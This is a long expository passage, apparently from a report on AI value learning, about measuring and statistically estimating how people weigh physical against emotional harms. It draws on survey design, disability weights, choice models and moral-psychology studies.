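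If one judge prices both harms and uses the same translation factor for each, the factor cancels. A designer should therefore never compute an exchange rate from one group's prices for injuries and another group's prices for distress. Another remedy is to give all judges the same reference point, which psychologists call a modulus. The designer could tell them that Anna's wrist counts as 100 points and ask how many points other harms deserve. Sunstein reports that people agree much more about the brightness of lights or the loudness of noises when researchers supply a modulus. Using Anna's wrist as the modulus also makes judges compare each harm with an injury, which should weaken normalization.

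### Choosing the worse of two harms

Asking judges which of two harms is worse can make them compare emotional harm with physical harm, but each answer gives only a bound on the exchange rate. If a judge says that four months of Ben's distress is worse than Anna's wrist injury, their exchange rate is less than four months of distress for the injury, but it could be three months or three days. To narrow it down, the designer has to ask about other durations.

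Putting two cases side by side can also change which considerations people act on. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) tested this with two versions of the trolley problem. In the "divert" version, flipping a switch diverts a runaway boxcar from three workers to one. In the "drop" version, flipping a switch drops a man through a trapdoor in front of the boxcar, killing him but saving five workers. Some of the 300 participants read only one version. Others read that both emergencies were happening at once and that they had time to flip only one switch, or neither.

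| | Each case alone (%) | Both cases together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Divert (saves three) | 75.5 | 18.1 |
| Drop (saves five) | 41 | 45 |
| Neither switch | – | 37.2 |

Having an additional option would have somewhat reduced support for diverting among people who saw both versions, but it does not explain why the order reversed. The researchers think that people who face a conflict look for a principle they can state, such as saving the most lives or never causing harm. Few people can explain why diverting a boxcar onto someone is better than dropping someone in front of it.

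In a third experiment, 330 participants judged how moral each action was, without the option of doing nothing. Those who saw only one version gave diverting an average of 6.0 out of 10 and dropping 5.0. Those who compared the two slightly favoured dropping, by 0.45 points on a scale from −5 to 5 (p = .035). This reversal is much weaker than the one in the choices.

The comparison led people to give more weight to the number of victims and less to the method of killing, which is encouraging for a designer who wants to measure severity. In the wrist example, the number that should count is n. A judge who sees only "four months of distress" has nothing to compare it with, just as someone who reads only the divert story has no reason to think that three is a small number of people to save.

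But comparative judgements aren't necessarily more accurate than isolated ones. Sunstein and colleagues consider them an improvement because, they argue, people would reject the pattern of their own isolated judgements if they saw it. The legal scholar Mark Kelman replied that people often judge better without such a global view. Comparisons can also exaggerate differences. Sunstein and colleagues cite research in which people found China more different from North Korea than North Korea from China. They acknowledge that a similar asymmetry could make an injury look worse when people compare it with a financial loss than when they compare the loss with the injury. This effect may explain part of the rise from $1 million to $2.25 million.

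The better reason to ask people to compare harms is that the system will have to make similar comparisons. For example, when it answers a question about a mole, it has to weigh the fear its wording could cause against the risk of a missed illness. Judges who have never compared those two harms haven't told the system how to weigh them.

### Real consequences and the option of "neither"

Hypothetical choices have no consequences for the judge, so people might choose differently if something were at stake. Researchers can't inflict serious injuries to test this, but they can offer choices about money or small discomforts. These choices show whether people stand by their answers, but provide little evidence about grave harms. *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable* (Berman and Kupor, 2020) also found that the other options on offer still influenced people's choices when the stakes were real.

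In one of their studies, 331 registered Democrats and Republicans chose how to split a real donation, which the researchers would make if the participant won a raffle. One group could give $2 to their own side and nothing to the opposing side, or $4 to their own side and $1 to the opposing side. For the second group, both options gave the opposing side $2 more, so participants could give $2 to each side, or $4 to their own side and $3 to the opposing side.

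Let b be the good a participant sees in a dollar for their own side, and h the harm they see in a dollar for the other side. In the first group, the larger donation is better if 4b − h > 2b. In the second, it is better if 4b − 3h > 2b − 2h. Both conditions reduce to h < 2b, which means that a dollar for the other side is less than twice as bad as a dollar for their own side is good. Yet 35.1% of the first group chose the larger donation, compared with 67.5% of the second.

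Berman and Kupor found similar differences in all six of their studies, with 2,152 participants in total. People accepted a trade-off more readily when every option required them to do some harm.

| Trade-off | Accepted when they could avoid all harm (%) | Accepted when they could not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy one more acre of rainforest to feed 400 more families | 46.1 | 78.4 |
| Take one more dying child off life support to fund cancer research | 28.6 | 69.9 |
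| Give the opposing party $1 more so that one's own gets $2 more | 35.1 | 67.5 |
| Enlarge a hole in the ozone layer to feed 3 million more children | 21.6 | 61.5 |
| Push one more person in front of a trolley to save several | 25.5 | 38.6 or 59.3 |
| Destroy one more acre of rainforest for four more water plants: people who called this unacceptable at any price | 42.0 | 67.1 |
| The same trade-off: everyone else | 68.4 | 74.0 |

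In the life support study, participants who could not avoid harm accepted a worse bargain, in which the additional death raised $49,200 for research instead of $60,000. In the trolley study, when participants could choose to push nobody, pushing one person saved three lives. When they had to push at least one person, 38.6% pushed a second to save two more lives, and 59.3% did so to save three more. Some people on the track died whatever participants chose, so refusing to push anyone avoided a harmful act but not a harmful outcome.

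One way to describe these results is to suppose that people attach a fixed penalty c to doing any harm at all. Let w be the weight of the additional harm and B the additional benefit. People who can avoid harm accept the trade-off if B > w + c. For people who can't avoid it, c applies to every option, so they accept if B > w. A choice model without c would include it in the estimate of w, making that estimate too high.

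Berman and Kupor suggest a somewhat different explanation, that people who must do harm anyway want it to have been worthwhile, much as people keep spending to justify money they have already spent. If so, answers to unavoidable dilemmas may underestimate the weight.

A question meant to measure harm weights therefore shouldn't include the option "neither", which lets judges express their reluctance to do harm but hides how they rank the two harms. If a question has to describe an action, the designer can offer "neither" and then ask what the judge would choose without it. Barak-Corren and colleagues did this in their second experiment. Of 30 people who said they would flip neither switch, 19 then chose to drop the man and 9 to divert the boxcar.

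Asking the judge which harm is worse avoids the difficulty, because Anna and Ben suffer their harms whatever the judge answers. It is useful to also offer the answers "equally bad" and "I can't compare these". The designer should keep these two separate, because only "equally bad" gives an exchange rate between the harms.

A designer also should not treat a refusal to trade as an infinite weight. In the last of Berman and Kupor's studies, 76.2% of participants said that no benefit could justify cutting down rainforest trees. Yet 42% of these people chose to destroy an acre in return for four more water plants, even though they could have chosen a plan that did no damage.

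### Searching for the point where two harms are equal

An equivalence question asks for the exchange rate between two harms. The designer could ask directly how many months of Ben's distress would be as bad as Anna's wrist injury, or could estimate the number through a series of comparisons. If the judge says that four months of distress is worse than the injury, the next question uses two months. If the judge then says that the injury is worse, the next uses three. A few such questions usually narrow the range for each judge more than the same number of randomly chosen comparisons would.

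The search depends heavily on its early steps, because a judge who misreads the second question sends it in the wrong direction, and the starting number may influence every answer. Sunstein and colleagues found that juries rely on the plaintiff's demand because they have few other figures to start from. A judge who has never compared distress with broken wrists also has few figures to start from. An exchange rate can also depend on the amounts of harm compared, so the result may not hold for a wrist that takes twelve weeks to heal.

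### Disability weights as a precedent

The largest attempt to put mental and physical conditions on one scale is the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates how much health people lose to every disease and injury. The study gives each condition a disability weight from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (equivalent to death). A year lived with a condition weighted 0.2 counts as losing a fifth of a year of life.

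The weights come from surveys of the general public, which *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015* describes. Respondents read about two hypothetical people in different states of health and said which one was healthier. They included adults in nine countries, among them Bangladesh, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and people who took an open internet survey. The 2015 edition of the study had weights for 235 health states, covering conditions as different as depression, anxiety and injuries.

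Researchers have since repeated the exercise elsewhere. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* covered 255 health states in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. In *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, 37,318 people each answered 15 paired comparisons drawn from 231 health states. Statistical models can use such choices to estimate how far apart the conditions are, as the Bradley–Terry model does with a language model's answers.

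Comparisons between living people do not show how bad any condition is relative to death. The surveys therefore include population health equivalence questions, which ask people to weigh preventing deaths against preventing non-fatal illness. In a simplified, invented example, one programme prevents 1,000 deaths and another prevents a lifelong condition in N people. If a respondent considers the programmes equally valuable at N = 5,000, the condition has a weight of 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2.

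The Japanese weights ranged from 0.004 for mild anaemia to 0.707 for an untreated spinal cord injury at the neck, which makes the spinal injury about 177 times as bad. This ratio is very uncertain. The 95% uncertainty intervals run from 0.001 to 0.009 for the anaemia and from 0.527 to 0.842 for the injury, so combining their extremes gives ratios from 59 to 842. The absolute error in the anaemia weight is so small that it hardly affects an estimate of national health, but it greatly affects an exchange rate calculated by dividing by that weight.

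People can agree closely on which conditions are worse and still differ considerably on how much worse they are. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, reported a broadly shared set of values across cultures. The Japanese weights also correlated highly with the global ones, but the weights for 55 of the 226 comparable health states (24.3%) differed by more than a factor of two.

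The equivalence questions are a weak point. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* found that people gave consistent answers when they repeated the paired comparisons, but it left out the equivalence questions because earlier online surveys had produced poor data. The study took its anchor from the global weights instead, so the Dutch public did not decide how the conditions compare with death. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (Ock, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) tried to do without equivalence questions by adding "full health" and "being dead" to the states that people compared.

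Other limitations matter more for harm weights than for health statistics. People who are grieving or have been humiliated can be in good health, so asking who is healthier may miss much of what makes emotional harm bad. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) report in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* that the wording of the descriptions also affects the weights. The respondents were mostly imagining the conditions, which may feel different to people who live with them.

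Duration is the biggest difficulty for the wrist example. Salomon and colleagues found that people gave nearly the same answers whether the survey described conditions as temporary or chronic (r = .981). This is reasonable when the question is who is healthier, since someone with a fever is ill today however long it lasts. But it means the comparisons can't show how the harm grows with n. The burden of disease calculation just multiplies the weight by the time.

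Suppose a wrist in a cast has a weight of 0.04 and severe distress has a weight of 0.40 (both numbers are invented). Six weeks in a cast would then be as bad as 0.04 × 6 ÷ 0.40 = 0.6 weeks of distress, or about four days. A judge who compared the whole episodes might agree, or might say the cast is as bad as four months of distress. A designer can only find out by including the durations in the question.

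### A protocol for collecting the judgements

For the wrist example, a reasonable main format is a choice between two complete episodes in which nobody causes the harm and both durations are stated. In an invented design, Anna's wrist takes 3, 6 or 12 weeks to heal, and Ben's distress lasts a week or 1, 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. This gives 18 pairs, and each judge sees 12 of them. Varying both durations shows whether doubling the healing time doubles the length of distress that judges consider equally bad. Other judges should compare different injuries with grief, humiliation or fear, because one pair of stories can't represent all physical and emotional harm.

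The designer should randomise the order of the pairs, put each harm on the left half the time, and ask equally often whether Ben's distress is worse than Anna's injury and whether her injury is worse, so that the direction of the comparison doesn't favour one kind of harm. Each judge should also start at a random value of n, so that the designer can test whether starting with two years of distress rather than a week changes the exchange rate people end up with.

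Each judge answers four of the pairs again near the end, with the sides swapped. If people contradict themselves on a quarter of these pairs, we can't expect any choice model to predict their individual answers perfectly. Measuring changes over weeks or months requires a later session.

Judges also answer two questions that check whether they are paying attention. In one, they choose between three and six months of the same distress, where six months is clearly worse. In the other, they say how long Ben's distress lasted in the pair they have just read. The designer should decide beforehand which failures will exclude a judge, and should report the results with and without the excluded judges. Berman and Kupor excluded 72 of the 403 participants in their donation study for failing an attention check. Excluding that many people can change whose values the system learns.

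One randomly chosen group should rate the same episodes one at a time, and another should look for the duration of distress that is as bad as the wrist injury. If the injury matches one month of distress in the ratings but six months in the comparisons, the difference is an effect of the question format. The designer shouldn't report either figure as how the public weighs the two harms without saying which question produced it.

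## Estimating the weights from the judgements

A judge who thinks that four months of Ben's distress is worse than Anna's broken wrist may answer differently on another day, and other judges will disagree. The Bradley–Terry model, which the psychologist Duncan Luce extended to choices among more than two options, allows for this variation. For harms A and B, it can take this form:

P(B judged worse than A) = v(B) / (v(A) + v(B))

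Here v is how bad a harm is, which we can take to be its weight times its amount. Reward models use the same formula, but write it in terms of r, the natural logarithm of v, so the fraction becomes σ(r(B) − r(A)).

In the wrist example, let a be the weight of the broken wrist and b the weight of one month of severe distress. Then n months of distress have a badness of bn, and

P(distress judged worse) = bn / (a + bn) = n / (n + a/b)

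The weights appear only as the ratio a/b, so the designer cannot estimate a or b separately, however many answers people give. The designer can give the wrist a weight of 1 and express everything else relative to it.

Suppose that 300 judges each answer one question, 100 for each of three durations of distress. Suppose also that the share who judge the distress worse than the wrist injury is 25% in the one-month group, 50% in the three-month group and 75% in the nine-month group. The formula fits these percentages exactly if a/b = 3, because it then gives 1/4, 3/6 and 9/12. The exchange rate is therefore three months of distress per wrist injury, so each month has one third of the injury's weight.

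Other choice models use the difference in badness instead of the ratio, giving P = σ(c(bn − a)), where c sets how sharply the answers respond to that difference. The table shows both models, and the difference model is fitted to the answers for one and three months.

| Months of distress | Invented answers (%) | Ratio model (%) | Difference model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
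| 9 | 75 | 75 | 96 |
| 24 | – | 89 | almost 100 |

The two models give the same exchange rate here but differ on how quickly judges become unanimous. The ratio model is more plausible for durations, because the difference between one month and three probably seems larger to people than the difference between 21 months and 23. A designer should still fit both, since real answers may not cross 50% at any duration the judges were asked about, in which case the choice of model also affects the exchange rate.

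### How precise the estimate is

With 300 answers, the estimate of three months has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3 to 3.8 months. The calculation uses the natural logarithm of the exchange rate. Each answer contributes p(1 − p) units of information about that logarithm, where p is the probability that the judge calls the distress worse. An answer contributes 0.1875 units at one month, 0.25 at three and 0.1875 at nine, so 100 answers at each duration contribute 62.5 units. The standard error is 1/√62.5 ≈ 0.126, and the interval runs from 3 × e^(−0.248) to 3 × e^(0.248).

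A question is most informative when judges are evenly split. An answer at 24 months would add only about 0.1 units of information, because most people would say the distress is worse whether their exchange rate was two months or four.

The interval also assumes that the 300 answers are independent. If the same 100 judges had answered all three questions with perfect consistency, the percentages would be the same but the interval would widen to about 2.1 to 4.3 months. A consistent judge who considers one month of distress worse than the wrist injury will say the same of three months and nine months, so their later answers add less information.

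Even precise data can leave the shape of the scale uncertain. Suppose the answers were 10%, 50% and 90%. The exchange rate would still be three months, but the formula that fits would be n² / (n² + 9). The steeper curve could mean that judges answer more consistently, or that distress gets worse with the square of its duration, which would make six months four times as bad as three. The designer cannot tell which from these comparisons, but could ask about combinations, such as whether one six-month episode is worse than two separate three-month episodes.

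Judges also have to compare physical harms with emotional ones. If they compared injuries only with other injuries, and distress only with grief or humiliation, the designer could multiply every emotional weight by ten without changing any predicted answer. Comparing the wrist injury with distress fixes the emotional weights relative to the physical ones. But if that is the only comparison between the two kinds of harm, and the exchange rate estimated from it is 20% too high, every other exchange rate between them will also be 20% too high. It is safer to have judges make several such comparisons, such as a burn with grief and a concussion with humiliation.

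### Estimating group and individual weights together

The three-month exchange rate describes the group. It could come from judges who all think three months is about right but often waver, or from judges who are certain of their answers but disagree with each other. To tell these apart, the designer needs several answers from each person.

A dozen answers are not enough to estimate one person's exchange rate accurately. In the invented design for the wrist example, each judge sees 12 pairs. Even if all 12 were close calls, they would provide only 3 units of information. If a judge's estimated rate were three months, the true rate could then be anywhere from about one month to nine months.

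A hierarchical model improves on this by estimating the individual and group rates together. It assumes, for example, that

ln(rate of judge i) ~ Normal(ln(group rate), τ²)

where τ measures how much judges differ. Suppose one judge's answers alone suggest a rate of 12 months, while the group rate is three. If the judge's answers are as uncertain as the judges are varied, the model gives the two sources equal weight and estimates six months, which is halfway between 3 and 12 on the logarithmic scale. With more answers from this judge, the estimate would move closer to 12. Statisticians call this pull towards the group "shrinkage". It reduces the average error, but it makes people with unusual values look more typical than they are.

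*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) uses a hierarchical model to explain how children could learn moral values from a few observations. Each person in the model gives some weight to six principles, which cover the person's own interests, relatives, members of their group, people in general, individuals who have cooperated with them and members of a wider cooperative community. Each person's weights vary around the average for their group, and the learner infers both the average and the individual weights from what people do. Once the learner knows that someone cares a lot about relatives, it can predict how that person will treat a cousin the learner has never seen.

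They tested this on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner mostly saw decisions by its own relatives and group, so it inferred their values quickly but remained very uncertain about the other group's. A designer whose judges mostly come from one country would face the same uncertainty about other countries, and a model that assumed a single average for all countries would hide it.

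The simulations show that the method can recover weights when people decide as the model assumes, but not that it works on human judgements. The model also takes each person's welfare as a known number and learns whose welfare matters, while a designer of harm weights first needs to find out how much a fracture or a month of fear reduces welfare. The statistical structure still applies if kinds of harm replace the six principles.

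A hierarchical model can also pool information across harms. The designer can assume that the weights of grief, fear and humiliation vary around an average for emotional harm, and estimate from the data how much they vary. The designer then doesn't have to give all emotional harms the same weight or estimate each weight independently of the others.

A 2022 survey used this approach with 74 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes and 1,598 participants in the UK and 2,375 in the US. Each participant saw six pairs and chose which act was more wrong, or answered that the two were about the same. The model for these answers adds two cutpoints to the Bradley–Terry model, so that a small lead for either act counts as "about the same". For example, if the cutpoints were 0.4 above and below zero on the log-odds scale, two equally wrong acts would each get 40% of the answers, and the other 20% would be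 "about the same".

The norm that an act violated, such as care, fairness or loyalty, explained 38% of the variation in wrongness among the vignettes in the UK and 31% in the US. Most of the variation was between acts that violated the same norm. If harms vary this much within their categories too, a single weight for "emotional harm" would be wrong for many of them. The survey doesn't provide weights for emotional and physical harm, because its main results group insults and injuries under care, and its participants judged wrongness. Someone could refit the model with separate averages for the two kinds of harm, but these would still measure wrongness, not harm.

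### Whether all harms fit on one scale

As n grows, n/(n + 3) approaches 1. The Bradley–Terry model therefore assumes that enough distress is worse than any given injury. Few people would object to this if the injury is a broken wrist, but many would if it is a death. Some may hold that fewer deaths are always better and that distress matters only when the number of deaths is equal. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because dictionaries sort words by their second letter only when the first is the same. Others may believe in a threshold, so that a year of despair can count against a death if enough people suffer it, but a frightening afternoon cannot, however many people have one.

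A choice model fitted to such judgements can produce a number that means very little, because the estimate can depend mainly on the largest number the designer asked about. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges compare one death with a month of severe distress for each of N people. Half of them call the distress worse when N is 1,000, and 70% do when N is a million. The other 30% follow a priority rule and would never call the distress worse, however large N is. The model would estimate an exchange rate of 1,000 people per death from the answers at 1,000, and about 430,000 from the answers at a million.

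The designer can detect the problem by asking judges about very large amounts and checking whether the curve levels off below 100%. Judges should also be able to answer that no amount would be enough. Berman and Kupor's rainforest study showed that this answer is evidence of a priority rule but not proof.

The main argument against priority rules links a death to distress through a series of small steps. Suppose one death is no worse than 10 people becoming completely paralysed, one such paralysis is no worse than 10 people losing both legs, and so on through milder harms down to a month of distress. If there are eight steps and each multiplies the number of people by 10, one death is no worse than a month of distress for 100 million people. Anyone who thinks no amount of distress is as bad as a death has to reject one of the steps, or deny that "no worse than" carries over from one step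 to the next.

Under a strict priority rule, even a tiny chance of preventing a death would also justify any amount of distress. A system that followed the rule would have to frighten every user who asked about a mole, even if it expected to save only one life in a billion. People do not follow this rule in their own lives, since they accept a small risk of death when they drive to a concert. A defender could limit the rule to deaths that are reasonably likely, but would then need to justify the choice of cutoff.

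The strongest argument for priority rules concerns harm to many people. When a million people each have a month of distress, none of them suffers anything comparable to dying, and a defender of the rules can argue that we should compare what each person suffers instead of adding it all up. This argument doesn't affect the comparison between Anna and Ben, because each harm falls on one person. But it does affect the mole example, where the designer adds up the fear of 990 people and weighs it against the illness of three. Judges who accept three months of distress per wrist haven't agreed to add up harm across people, so the designer also has to ask questions in which the number of people varies.

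### Evidence that moral judgements can be consistent

Experiments can test whether people's trade-offs fit any single scale. Most moral dilemmas offer only two extreme options, such as pushing a man off a bridge or letting five people die. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) devised a dilemma that allows compromises. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. It can fight with conventional weapons, in which case many soldiers will die, or bomb civilians so that B surrenders sooner. In one scenario, six million soldiers will die if A doesn't bomb, and bombing that kills four million civilians would save almost all of them. Participants could also choose to sacrifice one, two or three million civilians.

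The researchers gave 1,745 US adults 21 scenarios that varied in the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved per civilian. They then checked the answers against the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which economists use to test whether choices are consistent. Roughly, if someone's choices show that they prefer x to y, directly or through a chain of other choices, no other choice should show that they prefer y to x.

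Two of the scenarios show what a violation looks like. In one, a participant could save six million soldiers and no civilians, or four million soldiers and one million civilians. In the other, the options included saving seven million soldiers and no civilians, or three million soldiers and one million civilians. Someone who saved only soldiers in the first scenario but chose the mixture in the second would contradict themselves, because in the second scenario the option they had preferred saves more people and the one they had rejected saves fewer.

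A participant could violate GARP up to 152 times across the 21 scenarios, but the median for real participants was zero. Simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61 violations. A second simulation drew each answer separately from the real answers to that scenario, so that it responded to the numbers as people did on average, and had a median of 45. People who chose the same extreme every time only partly explain the low median for real participants. Of the participants who made compromises in the basic version of the dilemma, 59% never violated GARP, and 92% did so no more than seven times.

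Guzmán and colleagues also estimated the weights behind the average answers. Their formula for how right an outcome is, with one parameter rounded to 2, is

rightness = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

where c and s are the numbers of civilians and soldiers who survive, and α is the weight of civilians. When neither group had wanted the war, α was 0.61. If equal numbers of each survive, one more civilian is then worth √(0.61/0.39) ≈ 1.25 more soldiers. The exchange rate changes with the amounts. If four times as many soldiers as civilians survive, one more civilian is worth 2.5 more soldiers, because civilians have become relatively scarce. A model with a constant exchange rate would miss this and could never predict a compromise, except when two options happened to tie.

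The weight also depended on who had consented. It rose to 0.80 when the soldiers were volunteers and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. With equal numbers of survivors, participants valued one civilian about as much as two soldiers in the first case and one in the second. Death is no less severe for a volunteer, so these weights reflect what participants thought it right to do and cannot serve as harm weights.

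The study is good evidence that ordinary people can make many related trade-offs without contradicting themselves, but weaker evidence against priority rules. Someone who spares every civilian in all 21 scenarios never violates GARP either, and 14% of participants did that in the basic version, as did 36% when the soldiers were volunteers. No scenario saved more than seven soldiers per civilian sacrificed, so these participants may follow a priority rule or may just give civilians a large weight. More importantly, both sides of the dilemma are deaths, and people who weigh one death against another may still refuse to weigh a death against distress.

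### The dispute over what produces these judgements

Guzmán and colleagues presented their results as a refutation of Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory, calls it perhaps the most influential account of moral reasoning to come out of research on sacrificial dilemmas. According to the theory, the thought of harming an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm in people, while they use slower reasoning to count the lives at stake. In 2012 Fiery Cushman and Greene suggested that the alarm's prohibition is "non-negotiable", so people cannot weigh it against other values, though they acknowledged that this was speculative. If they were right, people should always choose one extreme or the other, but 71% of Guzmán and colleagues' participants compromised at least once.

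Greene responded in a 2023 letter that his theory does not deny that people can make compromise judgements. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that this misses their main point, which is that a theory has to explain why the compromises are consistent with each other as well as why they occur. The simulation showed that merely responding to the number of lives at stake produces dozens of violations. They add that a later version of the theory, in which emotion and reasoning combine into one judgement, does not specify how many civilians a person would sacrifice.

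The reply is persuasive about the theory as it stands, but Cosmides and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no version of it could explain the results. Consistent compromises can come from a simple rule rather than a complicated mental calculation. A person who always saved half the civilians and half the soldiers would also satisfy GARP, apart from rounding, because that choice always maximises the product of the two numbers. Not everyone can have followed this rule, since the average share of soldiers saved rose with the number saved per civilian.

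A designer can estimate harm weights without settling this dispute. If someone's judgements satisfy GARP, the designer can describe them with a single scale, whatever mental process produced them. The designer would still need to test whether judgements comparing emotional and physical harm satisfy GARP. For example, judges could divide a fixed budget between preventing injuries and preventing months of distress, with prices that change from one question to the next.

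### Combinations of harms that nobody judged

Judges can compare perhaps a few dozen harms, but a system may have to weigh thousands. One way to cover the rest is to describe each harm by its features and estimate how much each feature changes the weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that constant fear doubles the weight of a month of distress and being unable to work multiplies it by 1.5. A month with both would then have three times the weight, even if no judge had seen that combination. But if fear is much harder to bear without the distraction of work, the true multiplier might be five.

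In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) developed a method for finding such errors. They analysed about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it couldn't spare everyone. Each of these decisions was between two groups of pedestrians. Their simple model gave each of 20 types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog, a fixed utility and added these up for each side. It also included penalties for making the car swerve and for crossing the road illegally. The model then used Luce's rule to convert the difference between the two totals into the odds of saving each side.

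They also trained a neural network on the same decisions. The network had over 3,000 parameters, compared with 22 in the simple model, and did not assume that utilities are summed. It predicted better once it had enough data, but its parameters don't explain why people choose as they do. The researchers therefore looked for dilemmas in which the two models' predictions differed most, worked out what the simple model was missing, added it and repeated the process.

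Researchers compare the simple model with the network's predictions rather than directly with people's answers, because the most extreme answers in a large dataset are often flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats, while in 44 similar dilemmas only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. The network had learned from all of these dilemmas and predicted 17%. The 99.4% was probably an error in the data, and a researcher who took it at face value would have tried to explain it.

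Comparing the simple model with the network revealed a mistake in the simple model. When a human was crossing illegally and the car had to swerve into an animal to avoid them, the model often predicted that people would kill the human, because the two penalties added up to more than the difference in utility between the human and the animal. Agrawal and colleagues corrected this by adding a rule that favours humans over animals. They also added similar rules for other contrasts between characters' features, such as young against old, for which they cite Kim and colleagues (2018).

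The rule for humans resembles a priority rule, but in the model it has a finite strength. The answers suggest that this is right, because some participants chose to kill humans to save an equal number of pets, which nobody would have done if everyone gave human lives absolute priority. The model also needed an exception for criminals. In a follow-up experiment, participants who had to choose between a person and a dog saved criminals at rates 11% to 28% lower than they saved other people.

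They also found an effect that an additive model would miss. In such a model, adding the same adult to both sides of a dilemma should change nothing. But when a child was crossing illegally, adding an adult to both sides made people less willing to save the child's side. The researchers think that people excuse a child who breaks the law alone but not one who is with an adult. In a new experiment, three of the four differences they predicted were statistically significant. Emotional and physical harms may interact in a similar way. A broken wrist might be worse for someone who is already grieving, or it might hardly matter to them, and an additive model would predict neither.

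Four rounds of corrections raised the simple model's accuracy in predicting decisions from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. No model could score above about 80.4%, because people who face the same dilemma disagree. The average gain is small, but the corrections removed errors that were concentrated in particular cases, and a system could encounter those cases often.

Using this method for harms requires a great deal of data. The network did worse than the simple model on small datasets, so with only a few thousand answers about physical and emotional harm, the simple model would probably work better. The method also extends only to new combinations of known features, so a network trained on 20 types of character cannot represent a twenty-first.

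### Entirely new kinds of harm

For a harm with unfamiliar features, the designer can make a first estimate of its weight from its similarity to harms that people have judged. If being stalked is much more like the fear in Ben's story than like grief, its weight should be closer to the weight of fear. The estimate depends on how the system measures similarity. A measure based on wording would put "a broken neck" next to "a broken wrist", while most people would place it nearer to a severe head injury. The designer could ask people how similar various harms are and train the system to match their answers. These questions are easier to answer than questions about exchange rates, but harms of the same kind can differ greatly in severity, as with a mild burn and a fatal one.

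A judge's weight for one harm can also help estimate their weight for another. For example, judges who give more weight to humiliation may also give more to social rejection. Suppose the logarithms of these two weights have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6. If a judge gives humiliation twice the average weight, the best guess for rejection is 2^0.6 ≈ 1.5 times the average. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues left such correlations out of their simulations for simplicity but note that their model could include them. Judging by the Moral Foundations Vignettes, correlations between emotional and physical harms would probably be less useful.

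The designer can learn more from a judge's reasons than from correlations. A judge may give a large weight to losing a hand mainly because they could no longer play the violin. They would probably also give a large weight to hearing loss, which could end their playing too, while a judge who dreads the pain of the injury might not. However, the designer has to ask for these reasons, and people can be wrong about them.

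A system can also use people's choices to estimate weights for harms that no survey covered. In the simulations of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, every observed decision was different, so the learner could not succeed by copying behaviour and had to infer the values behind it. A system might similarly observe how much extra risk patients accept from a general anaesthetic to avoid being awake and afraid during an operation. This would compare fear with physical danger in a case that few survey designers would think of. But the patients may be mistaken about the risk or simply do what the surgeon recommends, so the system would again have to separate what they value from how they decide.

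All of these methods produce a number for a new harm, even when that number is inaccurate. The designer can test their accuracy on a harm that judges have already compared, such as grief. This involves removing every question about grief, predicting its weight from the remaining answers and checking the prediction against the answers set aside. Removing a random tenth of the questions would be too easy a test, because other questions about grief would remain. If the predictions for ten harms are typically wrong by a factor of three, and the predicted exchange rate for an eleventh is four months, the true rate could easily be just over one month or as much as a year.

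## Separating what people value from the errors in their judgement

In the invented wrist example, judges whose answers follow n / (n + 3) appear to consider three months of distress as bad as the wrist injury. But the formula only describes their answers, and the judges may be wrong about how bad the distress is.

Take two invented judges. Clara pictures the distress accurately and thinks the wrist is as bad as 3 months of it. David thinks a broken wrist is as bad as 1.5 months of severe distress, but when he reads about Ben he registers only half of what Ben goes through. Let q be the share of the distress that a judge registers, and let a and b again be the weights of the wrist and of one month of distress. Then

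P(distress judged worse) = bqn / (a + bqn) = n / (n + (a/b)/q)

For Clara, (a/b)/q is 3/1, and for David it is 1.5/0.5. Both equal 3, so the two give each answer with the same probability at every duration. A judge who exaggerates the distress by half and has an exchange rate of 4.5 months would also match them, since 4.5/1.5 is 3. Asking thousands more questions would give a more precise estimate of this ratio, but would not show how much of it comes from a/b and how much from q.

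Questions about other harms don't necessarily help separate David's values from his errors. If he registers half of every emotional harm, he will still compare grief with humiliation correctly, because he halves both, and he will compare injuries with each other correctly too. He goes wrong only when he compares an emotional harm with a physical one, which is the comparison the designer needs.

Suppose a system must choose between advice that would cause David two months of severe distress and advice that would lead to a broken wrist. If it treats a broken wrist as equal to 3 months of distress, it would choose the distress. If it treats a broken wrist as equal to 1.5 months, it would choose the wrist. A system that learned from David's answers would therefore give him the outcome he considers worse. If he would reject those answers after seeing what Ben's months of distress were like, they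 were judgement errors.

### Why behaviour fits many combinations of values and errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer who knew what someone would do in every possible situation still could not rule out any set of values. They model behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward function can fit it, because the planner could be a procedure that produces that behaviour whatever the person values.

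Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation, and show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person values nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The person values exactly the things they do, and does them perfectly.
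- The person values the opposite of everything they do, and always picks the worst option.

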